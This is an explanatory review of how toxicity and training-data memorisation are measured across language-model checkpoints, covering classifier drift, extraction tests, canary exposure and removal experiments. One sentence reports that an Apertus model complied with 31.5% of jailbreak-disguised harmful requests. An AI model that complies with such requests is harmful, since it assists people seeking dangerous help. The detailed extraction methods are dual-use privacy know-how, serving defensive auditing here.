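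When real toxicity is rare, false alarms can hide changes in it. Suppose that 1% of continuations are toxic, and that the classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 2.8% of continuations, and most of these will be harmless. If real toxicity then doubles, the flagged share rises to only about 3.6%. Taking the worst of 25 continuations per prompt increases the effect of false alarms. If each harmless continuation independently had a 2% chance of being flagged, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 40%.

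The usual remedy is to have people read a sample. When Gehman and colleagues introduced the test, their own judgements agreed with Perspective API on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. The classifier may therefore be less reliable on machine-written text, although samples of 100 are too small to be sure. For a series of checkpoints, readers should see text from before and after any jump in the curve, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it. The sample should include unflagged text so that readers can find what the classifier misses. It should also be small because, as Pozzobon and colleagues note, reading highly toxic text can harm readers.

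Hartmann and colleagues also note that some developers use Perspective API both to filter their training data and to grade the model. Toxic text that the classifier misses stays in the data, the model learns it, and the classifier misses it again in the model's output. Using a different classifier for each task would help, especially if the two miss different kinds of text.

### When the classifier changes

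Jigsaw has retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without telling users, so the same text can receive a different score afterwards. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, though the paper gives the drop as 49%. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

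Much shorter gaps between scorings also changed the results. HELM had been running for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of its 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in a ranking that starts with the least toxic. Another research group had published an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for its method of reducing toxicity, but rescoring the same text a few months later gave 23.6%.

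The toxicity-scoring service could easily be retrained during a model's training run. If a team scored each checkpoint as it was saved, the toxicity curve would drop on the day of the change. Comparisons with an earlier model are at even greater risk. Hugging Face, for example, compared SmolLM3 with an older model's checkpoints. If a team made that kind of comparison using toxicity scores from two years earlier, the new model might look less toxic only because the service had become more lenient.

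Pozzobon and colleagues recommend storing the generated text and rescoring all of it before any comparison. This takes little storage, roughly 20 megabytes for 250,000 short continuations. The prompts also need rescoring, because their old scores determine which ones belong to the toxic group. The paper also suggests keeping a control set of texts and scoring it whenever a new model is added to the comparison. If those scores change, the scorer has changed. The human-written second halves of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences would make a convenient control set.

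Rescoring with Perspective API will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with the old service, but not to determine how the service would have scored text from a new checkpoint.

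The alternative is to pin a classifier by saving a copy of its weights and using that copy throughout. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can pin. The version it used was trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments. But Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, covers only seven languages compared with Perspective API's 18, and scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intent. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from the prompt, so the tester has to save the prompt too.

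A pinned classifier goes out of date as people invent new slurs. A team that has kept the generated text can run the old and new classifiers on the text from every checkpoint and show both curves.

### Early nonsense and decoding settings

At the start of training, a model writes meaningless strings of common words, which a toxicity classifier will usually give a low score. As the model learns to write sentences, some of them will be toxic, so the measured toxic fraction will rise even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an early checkpoint writes 1,000 continuations, and 200 are coherent, including 5 that are toxic. A later checkpoint writes 1,000 coherent continuations, including 25 that are toxic. The toxic fraction of all continuations has risen fivefold, but among coherent ones it is 2.5% both times. Every healthy run would probably exceed a toxicity limit set from the first few checkpoints.

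Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find, but Qian and colleagues saw something similar in a finished model. They altered AmberChat's activations to make it less toxic. As they strengthened the alteration, the share of toxic text kept falling, but the output became repetitive and nonsensical.

Some researchers guard against this by reporting language quality alongside toxicity. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) pairs Detoxify scores with perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure derived from the loss. Perplexity shows whether a model can still predict good prose, but a model that can may still repeat itself when it writes, so the continuations themselves are also worth checking. Wang and colleagues found repeated phrases in 2.9% of continuations from their smallest standard model and 1.4% from their largest. They also had people rate fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. If a tester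 removes incoherent text before computing toxicity, it is wise to report the unfiltered figure too, because a string of slurs may be both incoherent and toxic.

Decoding settings, the rules for choosing each token, also affect the score. *LLaMA* used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. This gives only one continuation per prompt, so it will seldom reveal toxic text that the model would write one time in fifty. Length matters too. *GLM-130B* (2022) generated up to 128 tokens but scored only the first complete sentence, because Perspective API seemed to give longer sentences higher scores. If later checkpoints write longer sentences, their scores could rise for that reason alone.

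Even the apparent source of a text can affect toxicity. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, putting Wikipedia's web address in front of the text lowered the toxicity of both models tested. All of these settings need to stay fixed during a run. Repeating the test at a few checkpoints with a second set of reasonable settings is also sensible, since a trend that appears under only one set may be weak evidence about the model.

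### Harms that don't sound toxic

*LLaMA* warns that its tests for toxicity and bias are not enough to understand a model's risks. Dangerous knowledge, for instance, is usually written in the tone of a textbook, so a toxicity curve would not reveal it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the next version of Apertus, describes the toxicity of its models' continuations as low throughout. Between the two versions, scores on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, rose by about 2% along with general ability. A toxicity curve would also not have revealed that the smaller model complied with 31.5% of harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, but with only 1.3% of direct ones.

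Toxicity scores can rise substantially and still be low. On PolyGloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual set of prompts, the smaller Apertus model's score rose from 4.7 to 7.9 between versions, and the larger model's rose from 3.7 to 7.0. A team watching for changes between checkpoints would want to know why the scores rose so much.

Toxicity scoring is even less useful for detecting deception. There is nobody to deceive when a model completes a sentence from a web page, and a false statement can be polite. To detect a lie, testers need a task where they know the truth and have some evidence that the model has learned it too. A private address copied from the training data would also get a low toxicity score, and testers would have to compare the output with the data to recognise it as a leak.

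## Testing released checkpoints for memorised training text

A memorisation test compares the model's output directly with the training text, so it needs no classifier. Outsiders can run one only when the developer has released both the checkpoints and the training data, so most of the evidence comes from a few open projects, especially Pythia.

### Extractability and the memorisation score

A passage is k-extractable if it appears in the training data and the model generates it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it. Testers normally use greedy decoding. If k is too small, many continuations are reasonable, and if it is too large, the task may become trivial. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) reports that most studies use 30 to 50 tokens.

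Extractability is all or nothing. The memorisation score is more gradual: it is the share of continuation tokens that greedy decoding reproduces in the right position. For a prompt of M tokens and a continuation of N tokens,

score = (1/N) × (number of positions i from 1 to N where the generated token M+i equals the original token M+i).

A passage is extractable if its score is 1.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, illustrate the score with invented ten-token continuations. In one, the prompt "The patient name is" originally continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." The model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7. In another, the original reads "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model writes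 "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". This scores 0.3. The words "on trial for tax" don't count as matches because the extra word "really" shifts them one place to the right.

The lower-scoring output is the worse leak because it names a defendant and mentions a tax trial, while the other output gets the patient's first name, sex and country wrong. The score measures only how closely the output follows the original wording, so a tester concerned about privacy also has to check which tokens matched.

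### The cost of testing a whole corpus

The forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text, takes about a third of the computation in a training step. Running the whole training corpus through one checkpoint would therefore take about a third as much computation as training the model, and running it through seven checkpoints would take more than twice as much.

Biderman and colleagues reduced the compute needed by testing only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. By the same arithmetic, testing seven checkpoints then takes about 7% of the training run's compute, although generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently. A tester who only wants to know whether a passage is extractable can skip generation and run the original passage through the model once. If the correct token is the most probable one at every position of the continuation, greedy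 decoding would reproduce the passage.

Most developers cannot test every training sequence, so they test a sample. Liu and colleagues sampled 360,000 of Amber's training sequences in all. At that size, the standard error on an extraction rate of 1% is only about 0.02 percentage points. But Amber's training data contains about 615 million sequences, so any particular one has roughly a 1 in 1,700 chance of being in the sample. Sampling can therefore estimate how much a model memorises, but it is unlikely to show whether the model has memorised a specific text. A developer who discovers that a hospital's records got into the training data has to test those records directly.

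### Predicting the final model's memory

Biderman and colleagues asked whether testing a partly trained checkpoint could show which passages the finished model would memorise. They imagined an engineer whose training data includes a small amount of text that the model must not memorise. If the test reliably predicted memorisation, the engineer could abandon the run before paying for the rest of it.

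The researchers chose Pythia because every model in the family saw the same data in the same order, and that order is public. They tested seven checkpoints spaced evenly through training, the last being the finished model, using prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each. They compared the checkpoints only on the first 23 million training sequences, which all seven had seen.

They treated the sequences extractable from each earlier checkpoint as a prediction of which sequences the finished model would memorise. Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished model memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that were predicted. The table gives their results for Pythia-12B, the largest model, with equivalent counts per 1,000 sequences that the finished model memorised.

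| Training completed | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 | 500 | 500 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 | 575 | 425 | 53 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 | 641 | 359 | 61 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 | 711 | 289 | 69 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 | 809 | 191 | 74 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 916 | 84 | 55 |

A positive result is fairly trustworthy from the start, since more than nine in ten of the sequences extractable at the first checkpoint are still extractable at the end. A negative result is not trustworthy even well past the halfway point of training, when the test still misses more than a quarter of the sequences that the finished model will reproduce.

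For the engineer, recall matters more than precision, because a miss means paying for the full run and ending up with a model that can leak the text, while a false alarm means giving up a partial run that would have turned out fine.

The finished Pythia-12B had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. If the same rate applies to the sequences in this comparison, a sequence that passes the test at the first checkpoint still has about a 0.8% chance of being memorised by the end, which is half the original risk. For a sequence that passes at the sixth checkpoint, the chance falls to about 0.14%, but by then the engineer has already run 86% of the training.

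Small models do no better as an early warning. Biderman and colleagues also used each finished smaller model to predict what the 12-billion-weight model would memorise. The smallest, with 70 million weights, had a precision of 0.956 but a recall of only 0.197. The 6.9-billion-weight model reached a recall of 0.795. Training it takes roughly as much computation as the first 58% of the Pythia-12B run, where the partly trained checkpoint had a recall of 0.711. A finished smaller model can therefore predict memorisation better than an unfinished large one trained with the same amount of computation. Biderman and colleagues found this pattern when the computation used for the prediction exceeded about 10% of that needed for the final run. Below about 1%, partly trained larger models did better.

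The results held when the researchers repeated the analysis on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, and the comparison between model sizes gave similar results when a match had to be twice as long. They also corrected an earlier draft, which reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. More optimistic figures for early checkpoints may come from that draft.

### When models learn and forget a passage

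In the Pythia results, about 8% of the sequences extractable at the first checkpoint were no longer extractable at the end. So models lose memorised passages as well as gain them, and when they do affects which checkpoints are worth testing.

Amber's checkpoints show roughly when memorisation happens. The extractable share grew during training, and each checkpoint had memorised the data it had seen most recently much better than older data. The average score for a given chunk of data dropped a little after the model moved on, then rose again without the model returning to that chunk. Liu and colleagues do not explain the rise. It may happen because a model that keeps getting better at English guesses more tokens of any passage correctly, whether or not it has seen that passage.

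*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the difference that training on a passage makes to the model's ability to predict it. An extractability test gives the same result only if the model could not have produced the passage without training on it. That assumption is safe for a long, unusual passage but not for a standard legal disclaimer.

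Nobody can observe how the same model would have turned out without a given batch of text. Lesci and colleagues estimate it with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They record how well the model predicts a batch just before training on it and again at a later checkpoint, and subtract the change on held-out text over the same period:

memorisation = (change on the trained batch) − (change on held-out text).

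Suppose the loss on a batch falls from 2.50 to 2.40, while the loss on held-out text falls from 2.50 to 2.43. The loss on the batch would probably have fallen by 0.07 even if the model had not trained on it, so memorisation accounts for the remaining 0.03. Lesci and colleagues use the log-likelihood of whole sequences instead of the loss, which works the same way. The method assumes that the batch and the held-out text would have followed parallel trends if the model had trained on neither. It gives only an average for each batch, so it cannot identify which passages the model memorised.

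They applied it to the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, using about 16,000 sequences and 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. This produced a memorisation profile for each model, a grid showing how much of each group of batches the model retains at each later checkpoint.

In the profiles, memorisation straight after exposure is strongest early in training and roughly follows the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Part of it then fades, and what remains levels off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass, many groups of batches no longer had a statistically detectable effect, and the model had best retained the groups it saw last. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps store new information strongly but also overwrite older information, while the smaller steps late in training overwrite less.

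This makes the timing of a test more important. Testing an early checkpoint gives no information about data the model has not yet seen, and the model may best retain the data it sees last. The forecasts by Biderman and colleagues cover only the first 23 million sequences, so they leave out the end of training. If the recency effect also holds in mid-training, which Lesci and colleagues did not study, developers should be especially careful to check the mid-training data.

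Studies disagree about whether a sequence's position in the training order affects whether the model memorises it. The original Pythia paper found that it made no difference. Lesci and colleagues think the conflict comes from different measures and statistical methods. Both groups have suggested placing sensitive text early. Biderman and colleagues wanted to give the engineer more time to detect a problem, while Lesci and colleagues expect the model to forget more of the text. If Lesci and colleagues are right, moving the text also changes how much of it the model memorises, which is what the engineer is trying to predict.

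The two studies' results for small models are compatible, because a small model can show how strongly a larger one will retain data from each part of the run without showing which passages it will retain. Lesci and colleagues found that the memorisation profile of the 12-billion-weight model is predictable from that of a 410-million-weight one. In the other study, a finished 410-million-weight model had a recall of only 0.401 when used to predict which passages a larger model would memorise.

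### Repeated and rare passages

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed individual passages through the training of six Pythia models. For each model, they took 64 passages the finished model had memorised. Half had more than five copies in the training data ("recited") and half had five or fewer ("recollected"). They compared these with 64 passages the model had not memorised, split the same way.

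In the 1-billion-weight model, the loss on recited passages had diverged from the loss on comparison passages by step 256. The loss on recollected passages had done so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the run. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, almost double the figure for the comparison passages. Strict extractability appears later because every token has to be correct. If each token independently had an 80% chance of being correct, the model would complete 32 in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. With a 98% chance per token, it would do so about half the time.

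Eichin and colleagues conclude that a large part of memorisation happens very early, but the training schedule makes this doubtful for rare passages. By step 1,000, the model had seen only about 1% of the deduplicated data, so a passage with five copies had about a 5% chance of having appeared. The early gap for recollected passages therefore probably reflects how predictable they are, or near-copies missing from the duplicate count, more than memorisation of the passages themselves. Lesci and colleagues designed their method to subtract this kind of difference.

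The main contribution of the study is an account of forgetting. Eichin and colleagues divide each change in the loss on a passage into contributions from the passage itself, from the other training data, and from weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. Each contribution is the product of three factors:

- how sensitive the loss on the passage is to changes in the weights
- how large a change the contribution makes to the weights
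- how well the direction of that change matches the direction that would lower the loss on the passage, measured as a cosine between −1 and 1

When the cosine is negative, the update makes the model worse at predicting the passage. For updates from a passage's own text, the average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, around 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages the model never memorised. For updates from other training data, the average stayed close to zero for recollected passages but became increasingly negative for recited ones. Training on other data therefore gradually weakens the model's memory of recited passages, and the model has to see more copies to restore it. Recollected passages stay memorised because other updates barely affect them.

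This would be bad for privacy, since a home address is more likely to appear once or twice than a hundred times. However, the sample includes only passages that the finished model still had memorised. It excludes rare passages that the model learned and then lost, so the study can't show how often that happens, and it doesn't contradict the fading that Lesci and colleagues measured. Eichin and colleagues also had to simulate the updates, because Pythia's public checkpoints lack the running averages that the training algorithm used.

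Eichin and colleagues then tried to predict memorisation from a single checkpoint. A linear classifier that used the loss and the factors above was right for 90.6% of passages at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, and for 96.1% at step 40,000. With the loss alone, it was right for 84.4% at step 10,000. These figures are far higher than a recall of 0.500, but they come from a sample of only 128 passages, half of them memorised. In a real corpus, perhaps 1.6% of passages are memorised. A classifier that was right for 90.6% of both memorised and unmemorised passages would then raise about six false alarms for every memorised passage it found. An engineer who wanted to rule out a leak might accept that, since the classifier would still find about nine in ten memorised passages. It would first need testing on far more passages, and Eichin and colleagues say that computing these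 factors for a whole corpus is infeasible.

They also tried to reproduce Biderman and colleagues' list of memorised sequences with the strict test, and could not extract between 10% and 20% of the passages. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between hardware and software setups, which can change the model's first choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Small changes in the weights between checkpoints could have the same effect, so some apparent forgetting may only be a switch between two nearly tied tokens. Using the same hardware and number format throughout a run would help. So would plotting the average memorisation score, which a single changed token affects much less as long as the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens each time.

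### What one greedy attempt misses

Greedy decoding produces only one output per prompt, but a real user can try many times. Small chances then add up, as they do in toxicity tests. If a single sampled attempt reproduces a passage with probability 0.01, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of reproducing it at least once. A greedy test would normally record that passage as safe. It can even miss passages that leak often. Suppose the model gives every token in a passage a probability of 100% except one, where the original token has 45% and another has 55%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, while ordinary sampling reproduces the passage 45% of the time.

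Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that a model will generate a passage's continuation exactly in one attempt. The tester runs the original passage through the model in one forward pass, without sampling, and multiplies the probabilities of the continuation tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if this chance is at least 0.001 when the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. Even this low threshold requires the tokens in a 50-token continuation to have an average probability of at least about 0.87.

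Exact matching also misses copies with small differences. Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original 50 tokens. There are too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, since even two substitutions allow more than a trillion. Estimating the total by sampling could take around 100,000 attempts per passage.

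They use beam search instead. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last token, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total can't exceed the true risk, because the search only leaves continuations out. The search takes about as much computation as 20 sampled attempts.

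Cooper and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, using 50-token prompts and continuations.

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, exact greedy matching, found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test found. The extra passages are unlikely to be chance matches, because the same tests gave rates near zero on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ends.

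Exact-match tests can miss memorised text because of trivial differences. In tests of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages became extractable only when near-verbatim copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the chance of an exact copy was zero. The model had a 78% chance of producing a near-verbatim copy of one passage, but the copy differed from the original by a space after a dash, so an exact-match test would miss it however many attempts were made.

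A near-verbatim copy can be as harmful as an exact one if the text is a page of a novel, but not if it is a telephone number, because a number with one wrong digit is no longer that person's. For personal data, a tester would do better to check whether the sensitive part is correct and ignore the words around it.

The gap between the tests also grew with model size. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, only 76 *Gatsby* passages needed near-verbatim copies to count as memorised. These are all finished models, and Cooper and colleagues leave applying their method during training to future work. If the gap also widens as a single model trains, a curve of exact greedy matches would understate how fast memorisation is rising. A team could check this with modest compute by calculating exact probabilities at every checkpoint and running beam search at a few.

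### How much a clean result rules out

An extraction rate is a lower limit on what a checkpoint can leak. Other prompts might draw out passages that the test missed, most studies test only one short stretch of each sequence, and later fine-tuning could make memorised text easier to extract. However, a model may reproduce a common phrase without having memorised any particular document, so a positive result can be ambiguous. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting canaries in the training data, which are sequences the model could not have produced by chance.

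Finding no extractable sequences in a sample does not rule out memorisation elsewhere in the corpus, even by the same narrow test. If a tester samples 1,000 sequences at random and none is extractable, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 1.8 million sequences in a corpus the size of Amber's.

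## Experiments with text planted in the training data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues point out in *Hubble* (2025) that researchers who only observe a finished model can rarely tell whether it reproduces a passage because the passage appeared repeatedly in the training data or because it is easy to guess.

Researchers who control the training data can separate the two causes by experiment. They prepare a set of texts, choose at random which ones to plant and how many times, and train the model. If the model predicts the planted texts better than the ones left out, it must have learned them from the planted copies. Researchers can also remove a memorised passage from the training data and retrain the model.

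### Canaries and exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard version of this experiment. Its planted strings, called canaries, have a fixed part and a random part, as in "The random number is 281265017". The tester knows every possible value of the random part, so they can compare the canary's probability with those of all the alternatives. The canary's probability alone would be little evidence of memorisation, because any decent model assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of unrelated words, whichever of the two it trained on.

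To measure exposure, the tester computes the probability of every candidate string, sorts them from most to least probable, and finds the canary's rank:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the canary).

A six-digit secret has a million candidates, which gives these values:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

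Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so an exposure of 19.9 means rank 1 for a six-digit secret but only about rank 1,000 for a nine-digit one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the same formula to supervised fine-tuning, also warns about this.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that a generation test misses. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the canary ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked candidate, which differed by one digit. But greedy decoding from the prompt "The random number is" would have got the first digit wrong, because the most probable digit was 0 and the canary starts with 2.

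It is practical to score a million candidates but not every possible 16-digit card number, so a tester can score a random sample and find what share is at least as probable as the canary. With 1,000 samples, this stops working at an exposure of about 10, because probably none of them will be as probable as the canary. For higher values, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate, so an estimate can exceed the theoretical maximum. When they tried to extract canaries with a maximum exposure of about 30, they always succeeded if the estimate was above 33 and never if it was below 31.

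Carlini and colleagues also tested the method on real secrets. A US regulator had published emails from the energy company Enron that contain employees' social security and credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on each affected employee's emails and measured the exposure of ten such numbers. Exposure ranged from 10 to 52, and they extracted three of the numbers.

### Exposure from checkpoint to checkpoint

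Carlini and colleagues also plotted exposure throughout training. They trained a small model with repeated passes through the same financial news, which had one canary near the beginning. Exposure jumped each time the model saw the canary and tended to drift down in between. It reached 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third. In a longer run, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on held-out text was also lowest. Stopping before the model overfitted would therefore not have prevented the memorisation.

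These jumps matter when a team compares checkpoints, because one saved just after a batch with canaries will look worse than one saved a thousand steps later, even if nothing is wrong with either. Spreading the copies evenly over the run would reduce the problem.

A gate on exposure is useful because testers know what chance would produce. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, every rank is equally likely, and the average exposure is about 1.4. Suppose a team plants 100 six-digit canaries once each and reviews the run if their average exposure exceeds 2. The standard error of the average is about 0.14, so chance alone would almost never trigger a review at any one checkpoint. A limit on the highest single exposure would need more care, because there is a 9% chance that at least one of 100 unlearned canaries has an exposure above 10.

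This gate would measure how readily the training set-up memorises rare text, but not whether the corpus contains private data. A team could also use it to test deduplication by planting ten copies of some canaries before that step. If deduplication works, those canaries should score about the same as canaries planted once.

Google has used the method on Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests sentence endings in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in its training data. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies of a canary among about a billion sequences raised its exposure only to 10. The results helped to set limits on how much the model could learn from any small group of users.

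Carlini and colleagues recommend planting canaries in a test model and training it exactly like the real one, but few developers could afford to train a large language model twice. Planting canaries in the real run seems to do little harm. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once in a model with 1.5 billion weights, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. The final loss on held-out text was 2.610 with the experiments and 2.609 without them, and accuracy on held-out benchmark questions was 55.2% with them and 55.5% without. Developers of open models still rarely plant canaries in their real runs, although Bordt and Pawelczyk mention Apertus as an exception.

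In one of the ten experiments, the training program also adjusted the training data automatically in response to a test score. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability the model assigned to some planted facts, then inserted more or fewer texts about them to keep the score on target. A similar program could pause a run when exposure crosses a limit.

### Removing text that a model has memorised

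Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested what happens when memorised passages are missing from the training data. They took the step-90,000 checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, gave it the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on, and looked for cases where it completed the next 25 exactly. Many of the memorised passages were software licences or other boilerplate, such as an advertisement for a family-history website. They sampled 1,000 of the memorised passages, replaced every training sequence that contained one of them word for word, and retrained the model from the same starting weights.

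The new model could still complete most of the passages. Bordt and Pawelczyk report a share of 74.4% in their main text and above 60% in an appendix that tracks the share over training. At most about a quarter of the original positive results therefore depended on an exact copy in the data. The true fraction may be smaller, because the researchers chose passages that the original model could complete at step 90,000, and it completed fewer of them at its other checkpoints.

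If a tester takes an exact completion as proof that the model trained on that exact passage, 744 of these 1,000 results are false positives. The researchers chose passages that a nearly identical model had already completed, so this error rate doesn't apply to text in general. Cooper and colleagues, for example, got almost no completions on Wikipedia text too recent to be in Olmo 2's training data. The false positives are probably concentrated in stock text that exists in many slightly different versions.

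An earlier study, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights, removed the passages the models had memorised from the training data, and retrained the models. When they removed exact 50-token copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they removed all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the new models completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

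The share may be higher in *Train Once, Answer All* because that study removed only 1,000 passages. Liu and colleagues removed all the memorised passages they found, more than 150,000 for their 1.6-billion-weight model, and many of these were probably variants of one another.

So the model had usually learned the passage from copies in its training data other than the one in the test. If a team finds a memorised home address at a checkpoint and rolls back to an earlier one, deleting exact copies of the page may not be enough, because the address may also appear on pages with a different layout. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a short post, each with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could then reproduce the original, though it had never been trained on the intact text.

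### Copies, corpus size and timing

The Hubble models show how much the number of copies matters. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted texts such as book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts. To keep the counts accurate, they also removed existing documents that matched a planted text.

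The models memorised a text better when the corpus contained more copies of it, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. If that holds at larger scales, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens correspond to about 950 copies in the 5.93 trillion tokens that the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on. Two corpus sizes are not much evidence for such a large extrapolation.

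The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on planted passages from recent Wikipedia text was clearly lower after four copies, but a test for exact completion showed no difference until 16. A team that planted its own texts could therefore detect memorisation earlier by comparing losses than by testing whether the model recites them.

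To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights, planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, and the intermediate checkpoints showed it forgetting them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Part of this increase could come from packing the copies closer together, but that would not explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because the copies were equally close together in both.

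Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same fading on a smaller scale. They replaced whole batches at chosen steps and tracked the loss on each. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on the batch, then gradually returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it. Testing a checkpoint saved soon after a sensitive document appears can therefore greatly overstate the risk at the end of the run, if the document doesn't appear again.

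### Where the prompt falls in a document

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, planted book excerpts of 4,096 tokens each, using between 1 and 128 copies. They trained two models with 3 billion weights on about 103 billion tokens. One read all its text in the normal order. For the other, the training program often cut a document into three parts and moved the middle part to the end, so that the model learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Developers use this method to prepare models for tasks such as completing code in the middle of a file.

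The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and tested whether it could reproduce the next 32, using the same probability threshold as Cooper and colleagues. With ten prompts from each of 33,720 excerpts, the normally trained model could reproduce 3,279 continuations and the gap-filling model 2,230. At 128 copies, however, the gap-filling model had the higher extraction rate. Its rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, while the other model's levelled off.

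The length of the continuation affects which model looks safer. When the test required a longer exact match, the gap-filling model needed more copies to overtake the other model in memorisation. A team that changes its training format halfway through a run could therefore see its memorisation score fall even if shorter fragments have become easier to extract.

Prompts from the beginning of an excerpt drew out much more of the original text than prompts from random places in it, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Both removal experiments used the first tokens of each document, which may be the prompts most likely to make models reproduce training text. A tester checking for a phone number halfway down a page should use the text just before the number as the prompt. The text after it seems to help less. When the gap-filling model had context on both sides, replacing the preceding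 text with an unrelated passage reduced its recall far more than replacing the following text.

### Facts without the original wording

A model can learn a private fact without being able to recite the document it came from. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues studied this with invented events in *FictionalQA* (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about each event, along with questions about the details. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document. They then fine-tuned existing base models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

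The models soon began to reproduce their training documents word for word, but reproduced almost nothing from held-out documents about the same events in the same styles. Shared facts and style were therefore not enough to produce false positives. This fits the evidence that near-identical wording caused the false positives in the removal experiments.

The models also became better at answering questions about the events, but not always under the conditions that made them recite text. They improved least after training on structured lists of the facts, and more when the same facts appeared in varied documents. When invented text made up half or all of the data, Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw verbatim memorisation but no sign that the models could use the facts elsewhere. They caution that some of the improvement may come from learning what the invented data is like in general rather than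 the particular facts.

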